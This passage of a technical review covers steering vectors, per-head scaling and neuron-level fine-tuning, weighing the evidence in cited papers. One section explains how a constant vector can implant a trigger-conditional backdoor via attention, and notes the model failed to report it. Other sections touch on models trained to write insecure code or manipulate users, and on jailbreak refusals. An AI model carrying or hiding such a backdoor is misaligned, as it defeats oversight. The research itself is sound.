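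Wang and colleagues tested replacing each adapter with a fixed vector, which they made by taking the main direction of the adapter's additions and setting its length to the average amount added along that direction. On the function task, these vectors matched the adapters in early layers, but they were less reliable and generalised less well overall. The adapters may therefore benefit from varying the strength of their additions.

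Averaging may also fail to find the best constant vector. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) compares averaged and trained vectors in image generators that reinforcement learning had improved, for example at drawing legible text. Adding the average change in activations to the base model recovered 12 to 79 per cent of the gain in six models. Vectors trained to reproduce the tuned model's outputs recovered 90 to 96 per cent, although they too were the same for every prompt. A weak averaged vector is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour needs an input-dependent update.

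### Vectors trained from scratch

Wang and colleagues also trained vectors directly on the three tasks, without an adapter to copy. These did at least as well as the adapters. Each vector was the same for every input, but the researchers chose where to add it. They added it at the last token before the answer for the choice task, and only at the codename for the other two. They thus supplied a condition that an adapter would have to learn. They also inserted the vector before a normalisation step in Gemma's MLP block, so the change that reached the residual stream could still vary somewhat with the input.

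Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the experiment to models that had learned to write insecure code or to manipulate a user into saying a secret word. They measured how often a model could correctly describe its own new behaviour:

| Update | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|
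| Adapter on every layer | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-one adapter on one layer | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector extracted from the rank-one adapter | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained from scratch | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A single vector therefore did at least as well as the rank-one adapter. The all-layer adapter still did better in the word game, even though the one-layer results come from the best layer.

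The vectors are hard to compare. On the function task, Wang and colleagues trained five vectors from different random seeds, and the cosine similarities between them were low. The trained vectors were also unlike the obvious candidate, the model's activation on the real concept minus its activation on the codename, even though it also worked well in early layers.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a reason to expect this. For small vectors, the change in the output logits is approximately Js, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

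J(s + n) = Js

and s and s + n have the same effect. The proof holds only under this approximation, and J changes with the prompt, so n would have to satisfy the equation on every prompt that matters. Their experiments are less convincing. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two vectors for sentiment with a cosine of −0.54 had statistically similar effects, but this would also happen if neither vector did much.

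The training procedure may offer a simpler explanation for the low similarity between seeds. Wang and colleagues started each vector as a random vector of length 1 and did not use weight decay, which would have gradually shrunk unused components. Any part of the starting vector that does not affect the loss therefore remains after training. If two runs add the same learned component g to unrelated starting vectors r₁ and r₂, the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors is only about 0.5 when g has length 1, and about 0.2 when g has length 0.5. Subtracting the starting vectors before comparing would show how much of the difference came from training.

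Low similarity between vectors for different tasks needs the same caution. Bozoukov and colleagues found cosines near zero between vectors for risky choices and for insecure code, and concluded that the model represents the two separately. They then removed from each vector its component along the other task's vector, and each vector still worked. But even at the largest cosine they measured, 0.27, this removes only 7 per cent of a vector's squared length, so the vectors were almost guaranteed to keep working. Swapping the vectors between tasks is a better test. Models given the wrong task's vector described their behaviour correctly only 10 to 22 per cent of the time.

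### A backdoor from an unconditional vector

Wang and colleagues also trained a vector on a task that seems to require a condition. The model had to choose the risky option if a trigger appeared in the prompt and the safe option otherwise. They added the vector at the last token whether or not the trigger was present, yet accuracy on new examples of the same kind was close to 100 per cent.

The likely explanation is that the vector changes where the last token attends. Leaving out normalisation, adding s to the stream h changes the match between the last token's query and the key kⱼ of token j from (W_Q h)·kⱼ to

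(W_Q h)·kⱼ + (W_Q s)·kⱼ

The new term is large only for tokens whose keys point in a suitable direction. Suppose a head attends equally to ten tokens, one of which is the trigger, and the new term adds 3 to the match with the trigger alone. The trigger's share of the attention rises from 10 to 69 per cent, and the head copies much more information from it. Without the trigger, the vector is still added, but the matches and the attention stay the same because none of the frozen keys point in a suitable direction.

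In support of this, the backdoor stopped working when Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in all layers with those of the base model. They call this evidence preliminary, and it does not identify a particular attention head. The model also failed the out-of-context part of the task, which was to report that it had a backdoor. Ordinary adapters failed this part too, so the result does not show a limit specific to steering vectors.

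### Reasoning with one vector per layer

Steering vectors can also reproduce much of the effect of reinforcement learning on mathematics. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at the end of every layer, all together, in four models. On GSM8K, these vectors recovered between 88 and 100 per cent of full fine-tuning's gain. In three of the models they were 5 to 7 points behind full fine-tuning, while rank-4 LoRA was 1 to 2.4 points behind, so part of the gain may need an input-dependent update. Some of the improvement was probably in formatting, because two of the base models had scored about 1 per cent and training rewarded only correct answers in a particular format.

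Vectors trained together have the same problem as adapters trained together, since each one can come to depend on the others. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) therefore trained one vector at a time, in a separate run for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model tries each problem 16 times, and training makes an attempt more likely if it scores above the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has a weight of 0.75 and each incorrect one a weight of −0.25. The scores below are averages over six mathematics tests, and each recovery figure is the share of full fine-tuning's gain:

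| Trained part | Qwen score | Qwen recovery | Llama score | Llama recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.3 | 0% | 11.7 | 0% |
| Vector at the first layer | 35.1 | 71% | 21.0 | 63% |
| Vector at the best layer | 40.1 | 87% | 24.7 | 88% |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 77% | 20.1 | 57% |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 51% | 14.7 | 20% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 97% | 25.8 | 96% |
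| All weights | 43.8 | 100% | 26.4 | 100% |

The best layer was layer 16 of 28 in Qwen and layer 9 of 32 in Llama, counting from zero. But the choice of layer made little difference. In Qwen, 25 of the 28 layers recovered between 71 and 87 per cent of the gain.

These scores come from sampling, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Always taking the most likely token raises the base models' scores to 24.8 and 21.5 without any training. This increase equals 36 per cent of the gain in Qwen and 67 per cent in Llama, so much of the vectors' effect may come from making the model's choices less random. When both the base and the trained models always take the most likely token, the median single-layer vector still recovers about 71 per cent of the gain in Qwen but only 30 per cent in Llama. The evidence that one vector can recover most of the gain from full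 fine-tuning is therefore much stronger for Qwen.

Layers 23 and 24 of Qwen are exceptions, with recoveries of only 22 and 23 per cent. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25. A vector trained just after this step worked about as well as one at the end of layer 25. The low scores therefore reflect how poorly a constant vector passes through the normalisation step, and do not show that layers 23 and 24 are unimportant for mathematics.

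### How a vector's effect travels through later layers

The scores may be similar because an early vector turns into the vector that training would have found at a later layer. To test this, Sinii and colleagues recorded how each vector changed the residual stream at every later layer.

In Qwen, the change caused by the added vector stayed fairly consistent from token to token. One layer after the vector, its cosine with the average change was at least 0.8. The cosine fell as low as about 0.3 in later layers before rising again near the end. But the change soon stopped resembling the vectors trained at later layers. The change caused by the layer-14 vector had a cosine of 0.53 with the vector trained at layer 15 and only 0.11 with the one trained at layer 20. Llama showed a similar pattern.

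The researchers conclude that vectors at different layers use different mechanisms. Low similarity alone would not establish this, since different vectors can have the same effect. The researchers therefore trained more vectors at layers 14 and 15, which had to be perpendicular to the original ones, and each additional vector performed worse. This suggests that the directions are not freely interchangeable, although a perpendicular vector that works less well could still use the same mechanism. A more direct test would be to add the average change that the layer-14 vector causes at layer 20 to the base model as a constant at that layer, then measure accuracy.

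The effects of vectors added at different layers had partly converged by the end of the network. The average changes to Qwen's final activations from vectors at layers 0 to 26 had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, while the average change from the last-layer vector had a cosine of about 0.21 with the rest.

### The last layer and the logit lens

A vector at the last layer has no later blocks to act through, so it can only change the model's preferences among tokens directly. The logit lens is a simple way to read such preferences. The model computes the logit of each token v as the dot product of the final activation with a vector uᵥ for that token. If one leaves out the final normalisation, adding s changes the logit by

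Δlogit(v) = uᵥ·s

Applying this formula to any residual stream vector gives the tokens that the vector would promote if it went straight to the output.

The token closest to Qwen's last-layer vector was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. Ignoring normalisation again, the vector adds the same amount to this token's logit at every position, but the effect on its probability depends on how probable it already was. Adding 3 to the logit raises a probability of 20 per cent to 83 per cent, but raises one of 0.01 per cent only to 0.2 per cent. On 1,000 problems, the largest increases in probability were for "To" as the first word of the answer, where it was already plausible.

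Sinii and colleagues then put "To" at the start of the base model's answers without using any vector. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, which is about 75 per cent of the gain from the last-layer vector and more than a third of the gain from full fine-tuning. This suggests that the base model often started its answers badly. Many solutions presumably begin with a phrase such as "To solve this", and the base model often continues correctly from there. The first word doesn't explain all of the vector's effect, since the vector also affects every later token.

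The effect was weaker in Llama. The last-layer vector had a cosine similarity of at most 0.12 with any token, and the closest tokens were variants of "final" and "Step". Starting answers with "Step" also improved the base model. When the model always chose the most likely token, starting with "Step" worked better than the vector, which had almost no effect in that setting (21.6 compared with 21.5).

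The logit lens is less reliable at earlier layers because later blocks transform the vector before it reaches the output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The lens also gives mixed results for steering vectors. In Gemma, Wang and colleagues' layer 22 vector for safe choices promoted "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also "clarinet". The Tokyo vector promoted "teger" and "URI", which have no obvious connection to the city.

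Sinii and colleagues (2025) draw broader conclusions from such lists. They used a language model to group the top 50 tokens for vectors in Llama, and it found programming terms at layer 2, words about correctness at layer 17 and connectives such as "because" at layer 30. They suggest that the middle layers check each reasoning step and the late layers link the steps together. But a language model can probably find a theme in almost any list of 50 tokens, and the paper has no comparison with random vectors. The prefix experiment is much stronger evidence because a change in behaviour was predicted and then produced by other means.

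### The second-to-last layer and the value path

A vector added at the end of the second-to-last layer still passes through the last layer's attention and MLP blocks. Sinii and colleagues compared adding it before the attention block, between the two blocks, and after both. In Qwen, adding it after both blocks gave a score close to that of the last-layer vector. Adding it between them kept more than half of the vector's gain, which suggests that the MLP block is the main component that processes it.

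They then looked for the part of the attention block responsible for the rest of the gain. Adding the vector to the input of any single query or key matrix made little difference. But adding it both between the blocks and to the input of one particular value matrix restored the full gain.

This result does not require the head to move any information between tokens. Let xⱼ be the input to the head at token j, and aᵢⱼ the attention from token i to token j. If one adds s to the value input at every token, the head's output at token i becomes

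Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V (xⱼ + s) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ + (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ) W_O W_V s

The attention weights of each token sum to 1, so the last term is W_O W_V s (or sW_V W_O with row vectors). For example, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens, the head adds 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1 times this vector. The term is therefore the same constant vector whatever the head attends to. If s is present at only one token, the term depends on how much attention that token receives.

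The derivation leaves out the normalisation before the attention block, which divides each token's activation by its overall size. In the full model, tokens with large activations therefore receive less of s than tokens with small ones. The patching experiment avoids this difference by adding s after the normalisation, but that may make s stronger or weaker than it is in the full model.

Sinii and colleagues also trained a new vector between the two blocks. It scored 38.8, compared with 36.9 for the original. A vector can therefore achieve the same gain without the last attention block, even though the original vector made some use of it. The new vector promoted "To" at the start. It also promoted words about the process of solving a problem, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", as well as new lines and the symbols that begin comments in Python code.

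In Llama, adding the vector between the blocks kept about 70 per cent of its gain. No single head or matrix accounted for the rest, though several heads may contribute to it together. A vector trained between the blocks again did about as well as the original (19.9 compared with 20.1).

### Moving vectors between related models

If the vectors amplify something that was already in the base model, they might also work in other models derived from it. Sinii and colleagues tested this by moving complete sets of vectors between related models. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94 per cent of the gain it got from its own vectors. For Qwen2.5-7B, vectors from the mathematical version gave the base version 74 per cent of the gain from its own, and vectors from the base version gave the mathematical version 32 per cent. Vectors from the mathematical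 version lowered the instruction-tuned version's score by about one point.

Llama's results depended on the wording around each problem. With one prompt template, vectors from the base model raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 3.3 to 17.0, which was 74 per cent of the gain from its own vectors. With the template from the main experiments, the base model's vectors barely changed the score, from 11.8 to 11.7, while the model's own vectors raised it to 26.1. The vectors that transferred may therefore have mainly helped the model follow an unfamiliar format rather than do mathematics.

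### Where a vector works and where training acts

The single-layer recoveries in Qwen add up to about 20 times the gain from full fine-tuning, so they cannot be shares of that gain. Each one measures how much a constant vector added at that layer can improve the frozen model. A last-layer vector works mostly by changing the first word, and a vector one layer earlier also works through the MLP block. The best vectors are in the middle layers, where the mechanisms remain largely unknown. Full fine-tuning could use one, several or none of these mechanisms. The same limit applies to rank-one reasoning adapters and to adapters restricted to a band of layers.

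To link a vector to ordinary training, one could check whether the fully tuned model also starts its answers with "To" more often than the base model does. One could then measure how much of the tuned model's advantage over the base model remains when the base model is given the same first word.

Meral and colleagues made this kind of comparison between a steered image generator and one tuned by reinforcement learning. They blocked the same route in both models by letting the image tokens attend only to the base model's keys and values for the prompt text. Most of the gain disappeared in both, and they conclude that the two updates affect the image by the same route. This is better evidence than similar scores, but a prompt influences the image mainly through attention to its text, so two quite different improvements in following the prompt could both depend on that route.

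## Training one scale per attention head

A steering vector adds something new to the residual stream. One can also leave the stream's contents alone and train only how strongly each attention head contributes to it. Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, give every head one trainable number. If oₕ is what head h normally adds to the stream s, the attention block now computes

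s′ = s + Σₕ (1 + βₕ)oₕ

Each βₕ starts at zero and has the same value for every token, while all other parameters stay frozen. A βₕ of 0.5 increases the head's output by half, −1 switches the head off, and anything below −1 reverses the sign of its output. After training, one can multiply each head's part of the output matrix by 1 + βₕ, so that running the model takes no extra computation.

Training minimises

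−Σ log P(y | x) + λ(Σₕ |βₕ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The first term is the usual loss on the correct answers y, and the second keeps the scales close to zero. With p = 2, the default, the penalty is the length of the vector of scales (an L2 penalty). With p = 1, it is the sum of their absolute values (an L1 penalty), which tends to leave many scales at exactly zero, making the result easier to read. The two penalties gave almost the same accuracy in the only comparison, which used a sentiment task.

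### Why each scale belongs to one head

Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 32 heads, so the method trains 512 numbers, compared with 106,496 for a rank-one LoRA adapter on the query and value matrices. For attribution, it matters more that each scale changes the strength of one head and no other weights. In a rank-one query adapter, the column b has 2,048 entries, 64 for each head, so it changes all 32 heads in its layer. The scales also have no factor ambiguity, because different scales always give different weights.

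The gradient is equally specific. If gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream just after the attention block at token t, then

∂L/∂βₕ = Σₜ gₜ·oₕₜ

At the start of training, gₜ estimates how the loss would respond to a small change in the strength of head h alone. Later, gₜ also depends on the other heads' scales, as happens when layers are trained together.

The size of β, like the size of a LoRA adapter's weights, is a poor measure of its effect. If one head's output has length 20 and another's has length 1, a β of 0.1 on the first changes the residual stream twice as much as a β of 1 on the second.

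### Accuracy with few examples

Oikarinen and colleagues tested four models on six classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, news topics, emotions in tweets, phishing links, toxic comments and jailbreak prompts (attempts to make a model break its safety rules). They ran each experiment with ten randomly chosen sets of training examples. During training, every prompt contained ten labelled examples, because models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any training (in-context learning). When the researchers left these examples out on two of the tasks, accuracy fell by about 10 points for every method.

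With 10 training examples, training head scales gave an average accuracy of 74.95 per cent, compared with 68.27 per cent for LoRA. Its lead fell to 2.5 points at 30 examples, and at 100 examples LoRA was slightly more accurate, at 83.05 per cent compared with 82.68 per cent. From about 300 examples, other fine-tuning methods do better than head scales.

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the accuracies with 10 examples, averaged over the six tasks:

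| Model | Examples in prompt, no training | LoRA | Head scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54.5% | 55.7% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.3% | 68.7% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.0% | 78.5% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 70.2% | 81.8% |

In the two larger models, training the scales was no better than showing the model the same ten examples without training. LoRA's low average for Qwen3-8B comes partly from runs that seem to have broken the model. On toxic comments, LoRA scored 37.8 per cent, while random guessing between the two possible answers would score 50. Much of the scales' advantage over LoRA is therefore that training 512 scales can do less damage than training 100,000 parameters when there is little data. That is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that these tasks depend on the strengths of particular heads.

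### Which heads training strengthened

To see how many heads matter, Oikarinen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B to recognise phishing links, varying the strength of the L1 penalty. With 100 training examples, changing one head raised accuracy by about 2 points, and changing five raised it by about 4. The default penalty gave 84.0 per cent accuracy, about 13 points more than the untrained model with ten examples in its prompt. The five heads account for perhaps a third of that improvement, and the rest comes from many small changes. The untrained model did better, at 88.4 per cent, with all 100 examples in its prompt.

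Oikarinen and colleagues then compared the scales from four of the tasks, averaged over ten runs and several penalties. Most heads changed noticeably for only one task, but heads 14 and 3 in layer 15 became stronger in all four. The researchers suggest that these two heads contribute to in-context learning in general, perhaps like induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the prompt and copy what followed it. To test this, they adjusted only these two heads by hand. Switching both off lowered average accuracy on the four tasks from 70.68 to 66.81 per cent, and doubling their strength raised it to 71.67 per cent.

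The heads clearly do something useful, but the test doesn't show whether that is in-context learning or something else. If layers are numbered from zero, layer 15 is the last, so these heads can affect the answer only through the final MLP block and the output. They might just make the model more likely to answer with one of the allowed labels. Every training prompt contained labelled examples, so training also favoured heads that use them. Repeating the test on prompts without examples and doubling two other heads in the same layer for comparison would help.

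Head 11 in layer 14 became much stronger only on the phishing-link task. There, the last token of the prompt attended to the word "Phishing" wherever it appeared, whether or not the link was phishing. On the other tasks the head's attention had no clear pattern. Oikarinen and colleagues think the head is specialised in detecting phishing, but its attention pattern suggests a simpler explanation. In these models a token can only receive information from earlier tokens. The word "Phishing" appears in the instructions and examples, before the link to be classified, so what the head copies from there cannot contain information about that link. Unless its attention shifts between occurrences of the word, the head adds nearly the same vector for every link, much like a steering vector. This could still improve accuracy if the base model answered "Legitimate" too often. Counting how many legitimate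 links the model labels as phishing after strengthening this head alone would help to decide between the two explanations.

### Two heads that write in the same direction

A scale belongs to one head, but the training data may not determine which head should receive it. Suppose two heads each add the same vector d to the stream just before the answer, and the task requires one more d. Any scales with β₁ + β₂ = 1 then give the same output, and only the penalty distinguishes them:

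| β₁ | β₂ | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The L2 penalty is lowest when the heads share the change equally. The L1 penalty is the same in all three cases. Suppose head 2 happens to add 1.02d on the training examples. The L1 penalty is then lowest at β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.98, so head 2 gets all the credit. With ten different examples, head 1 might be slightly stronger and get all the credit instead. Under the L2 penalty, the scales would be 0.49 and 0.50, so the small difference hardly matters.

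Neither pattern measures how important the heads are. The L1 result makes head 1 look irrelevant, although it does the same job as head 2. The L2 result hides functions that many heads share. With ten identical heads, each scale would be only 0.1, and a reader looking for large scales would miss them all. Training might also stop before reaching either minimum, since both scales start at zero and at first grow at nearly the same rate.

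Statisticians know this problem from the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves that when two variables are equally good proxies for the same hidden cause, the lasso tends to select either one with equal probability. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, explains that the lasso may have several solutions when there are more parameters than observations, but that continuous random data give a single solution with probability one. That solution can still change completely from one dataset to the next. Head scales act through nonlinear layers, so these theorems don't apply exactly, but the cause of the instability is the same.

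*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that the heads credited with helping on a task can differ between training runs. To find out which heads a model needs for a task, Nam and colleagues trained one gate per head, between 0 (off) and 1 (unchanged). They fitted the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a penalty pushing them towards 1 and once with a penalty pushing them towards 0. A head helps if its gate stays open under the second penalty. For a set of syntax tasks in Llama-3.2-1B, 72.1 per cent of heads helped in at least one of ten runs, but only 1.2 per cent helped in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 81.1 and 38.3 per cent. Nam and colleagues conclude that several different sets of heads are each sufficient, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. They studied abilities that the models already had,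 but a newly trained set of scales relies on the same heads.

Averaging over ten runs, as Oikarinen and colleagues did, makes it less likely that the two heads in layer 15 stood out by chance. But it can't show whether one head can substitute for another. If each of two interchangeable heads gets a large scale in half the runs, their averages look the same as those of two heads that both matter a little. A better check would be to hold one head's scale at zero and retrain the others. If accuracy recovers and another head's scale grows, the first head was replaceable.

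### Scales for single dimensions

An older method, (IA)³, also trains only by rescaling, but works on individual dimensions of the activations instead of whole heads. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, multiply the keys K, the values V and the MLP activations in each layer by trained vectors:

softmax(Q(l_k ⊙ Kᵀ)/√d_k)(l_v ⊙ V)

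(l_ff ⊙ γ(W₁x))W₂

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, γ is the MLP block's nonlinear function, and every entry in the three vectors starts at one. (IA)³ was the only one of ten parameter-efficient methods to beat full fine-tuning in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 20 to 70 examples per task. In Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments, it averaged 67.88 per cent with 10 examples and 81.27 per cent with 100, both lower than the averages for the head scales.

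In Llama-3.2-1B, (IA)³ has 9,216 scales per layer. Of these, 8,192 belong to single MLP neurons and are as easy to assign to a component as a head's scale is. The 512 value scales are harder to assign. Different pairs of value and output matrices can have the same product, as with LoRA's A and B, so a single value dimension has no fixed meaning. This ambiguity does not affect the scale of a whole head. Groups of four heads also share values in this model, so each value scale changes four heads. The key scales change where a head attends, not just how much it adds.

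### What rescaling cannot add

For any one token, a head's scale can only lengthen, shorten or reverse the vector that the head already produces. Later layers may respond to the rescaled vector in new ways, but scaling can't supply information a task requires if no head carries it. Training head scales alone could hardly teach a model that "City 12345" is Tokyo, which Gemma learned through training a single added vector.

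In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to make this limit precise for methods that scale single dimensions. They prove that scaling the columns of a matrix cannot produce outputs outside the space those columns already span, whereas adding BA can. This restricts a single head, which in Llama-3.2-1B can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 2,048 dimensions, but it hardly restricts a whole attention block, because the columns of a full-rank square matrix already span every direction.

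They trained GPT-2 Large on medical text and then on seven other kinds of text in turn, using either scaling or LoRA. The medical training lowered perplexity on medical text by 2.9 per cent with scaling and by 9.8 per cent with LoRA. After the other seven, perplexity on medical text was still 2.2 per cent below its original value with scaling, but 22.6 per cent above it with LoRA. The model therefore learned less with scaling but kept more of what it had learned. Part of the reason may be that the changes were small, since the trained factors were all between 0.94 and 1.06.

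Adding something new to a head's output, rather than only rescaling it, seems to help. In *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025) trained both scales and added vectors for head outputs, with 200 examples per task, and found that the vectors contributed more to performance than the scales.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested only classification, and they expect the method to work less well on tasks that need fine control over a model's output. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on longer answers by studying refusals. It trained scales for a fifth of the heads in five chat models, using 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, and tested them on 2,115 harmful prompts, most of them disguised by jailbreak techniques. The models rejected an average of 71.2 per cent of these prompts without the scales,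 82.9 per cent with fixed scales, and 96.6 per cent with scales that each head computed from its query at every token. With either kind of scale, the models still answered about 98 per cent of harmless prompts. Strengthening and weakening existing heads can thus change open-ended behaviour, but fixed scales produced less than half the improvement that query-computed scales did. This may be partly because query-computed scales are more flexible, with 129 parameters per head in some of these models instead of one. They are also harder to interpret, because the same head can be strengthened on one token and weakened on the next.

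A more restricted version allows each component only two settings, normal or double strength, which turns the scales into a binary mask.

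## Training only selected neurons and attention heads

The methods in this section select a small set of neurons, attention heads or both, then fine-tune their weights and freeze the rest of the model. Scales and masks, which change a component's strength but not its weights, can be used to select the set. Unlike rescaling, training a component's weights can teach it to respond to new inputs and write in new directions.

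The methods differ mainly in how they select components to train. Some choose components that an earlier fine-tuning run changed, or whose activity predicts a behaviour. Others intervene on components and choose those that affect the behaviour. Only intervention gives causal evidence about the model before training, but the components it identifies are not necessarily the best ones to train.

### Which weights belong to one neuron

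In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, each MLP neuron has a gate vector gₙ in addition to its input vector uₙ and output vector vₙ. For an input x, neuron n adds the following to the block's output:

σ(gₙ·x)(uₙ·x)vₙ

In Gemma-2-2B, each of a neuron's three vectors has 2,304 entries, one for each coordinate of the residual stream, so a neuron has 6,912 weights. Each of the model's 26 layers has 9,216 neurons.

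In PyTorch, training only neuron n means changing row n of the gate and input matrices and column n of the output matrix. Column i of the gate and input matrices and row i of the output matrix instead contain the weights that connect coordinate i of the residual stream with all 9,216 neurons. Rows and columns are easy to swap by mistake because papers that write activations as row vectors transpose every matrix.

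### Keeping the other weights frozen

Gradient masking multiplies a matrix's gradient elementwise by a mask M, which has ones for the selected weights and zeros for the others. Plain gradient descent then changes the matrix by −η(M ⊙ gxᵀ), where η is the learning rate and gxᵀ is the gradient, so the unselected weights do not change. LoRA cannot isolate a neuron this way because the neurons share its matrix A.

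Most researchers don't use plain gradient descent, however. A common optimiser, AdamW, updates each weight θ roughly like this:

θ ← θ − η[m/(√v + ε) + λθ]

Here m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square, ε is a tiny constant, and λ sets the strength of weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. If the gradient is always zero, m is zero too, but the decay term remains. After T steps the "frozen" weight is (1 − ηλ)ᵀθ₀.

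The size of the effect depends on the learning rate and λ. Over 1,000 steps, a weight shrinks by only 0.02 per cent with a learning rate of 0.00002 and λ = 0.01, but by 9.5 per cent with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1. In the second case, a neuron whose gate is fully open would lose about a quarter of its output, because it multiplies three such weights together, even though it wasn't selected for training.

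According to PyTorch's documentation for *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, optimisers skip the step when a gradient is missing but carry it out when the gradient is zero. Removing the gradient doesn't work for freezing single neurons, because PyTorch treats the whole matrix as one parameter. One can instead turn off weight decay for that matrix, or restore the unselected weights to their base values after every step. Subtracting the base weights from the final weights shows whether any unselected weights changed. This check is essential for attribution, which depends on knowing which weights changed.

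### Neurons that an earlier fine-tuning run changed

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Focus on Neuron*, introduced neuron-level fine-tuning, or NeFT. Their selection rule needs a model that has already learned the task. They fully fine-tune a copy of the base model, then compare each neuron's weights w before and after:

similarity = (w_base · w_tuned) / (‖w_base‖ ‖w_tuned‖)

This method selects the neurons with the lowest similarity, returns to the base model, and trains it again with a gradient mask. The similarity is a cosine, so it measures rotation and ignores length. A neuron whose weights all doubled would score 1, the same as an unchanged neuron. A tiny absolute change can rotate a neuron with very small weights a long way, even though that neuron may have little effect on the output before or after the change.

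Xu and colleagues also define a neuron as a row of a weight matrix. In PyTorch's layout, this is correct for an MLP block's input matrix but not for its output matrix, so some of the selected "neurons" are probably coordinates of the block's output.

With 20,000 English–Chinese translation examples, using NeFT to train 9 per cent of Llama-2-7B-chat's parameters gave a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 28.7, compared with 22.2 for full fine-tuning and 27.2 for LoRA with a similar number of parameters. NeFT beat both in nine of ten translation settings, but from English to Māori it scored 13.9 and full fine-tuning scored 14.5. The full fine-tuning baseline looks weak, however, because on the 20,000 English–Chinese examples it did worse than training only the model's token embeddings, which scored 23.5. Full fine-tuning may have overfitted or used an unsuitable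 learning rate, in which case training fewer weights would help almost regardless of which ones they were.

To test the selection, Xu and colleagues started with the 3 per cent of neurons that had rotated most and added more from either end of the ranking. Adding neurons that had rotated a lot always worked better than adding those that had barely rotated, and the score fell as the share of barely rotated neurons grew. The ranking therefore contains useful information, but because the test compared the two extremes, it is weaker evidence about how the top neurons compare with typical ones.

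The selection is fairly stable. Two selections of 3 per cent of the neurons, each made using a separate set of 20,000 training examples, overlapped by 63 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent expected by chance. Neurons chosen after 800 training steps gave almost the same translation score as those chosen after full training (28.5 compared with 28.7).

NeFT starts from an ordinary fine-tuning run, so it provides more evidence than most selection methods about where such training acts. However, it still measures the size of changes and shares the problems of other methods that do so. Xu and colleagues found that many of the neurons whose activity shifted most were not among those they had trained, as we would expect if frozen neurons mediate part of the effect.

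### Neurons that are steadily active

Later methods avoid the need for a tuned model. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning*, run the training prompts through the base model once and record each neuron's activity at the last token. They keep neurons that are active and vary little from prompt to prompt:

R = standard deviation / mean < 0.1

For example, a neuron with a mean activity of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has R = 0.05 and passes. A neuron with an activity of 3 on half the problems and 0.2 on the rest has R = 0.88 and fails. The share of neurons selected was between 12 and 17 per cent for GSM8K and between 1 and 7 per cent for biomedical instructions.

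Wu and colleagues call these task-knowledge neurons, but the selection rule doesn't require any connection to the task. A neuron with the same activity on every text would meet it. Chat prompts normally end with the same formatting token, so some of the selected neurons may be responding only to that token.

Training these neurons might also work partly because they provide a convenient way to add a constant vector to the residual stream. If a neuron's activity is about c on every prompt, changing its output vector by δv adds about cδv to the residual stream on every prompt. At the last token of the prompt, this is equivalent to adding a steering vector.

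The full method also selects training examples and adds a loss term that keeps activations near their original values. The GSM8K accuracies below are for neuron selection alone. NCFT, the strongest competing method in the comparison, uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron affects the loss.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | NeFT | NCFT | NCFT with matched number of neurons | Steadily active neurons |
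|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.9% | 83.6% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.7% | 74.4% | 77.6% | 80.6% | 79.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.2% | 56.7% | 57.9% | 58.4% | 58.0% |

In the matched column, NCFT uses the same share of neurons as the stability rule. On average, the stability rule scores 1.4 points higher than NCFT without matching and no higher with matching. On this task, the rule's advantage therefore seems to come from how many neurons it chooses, not which ones.

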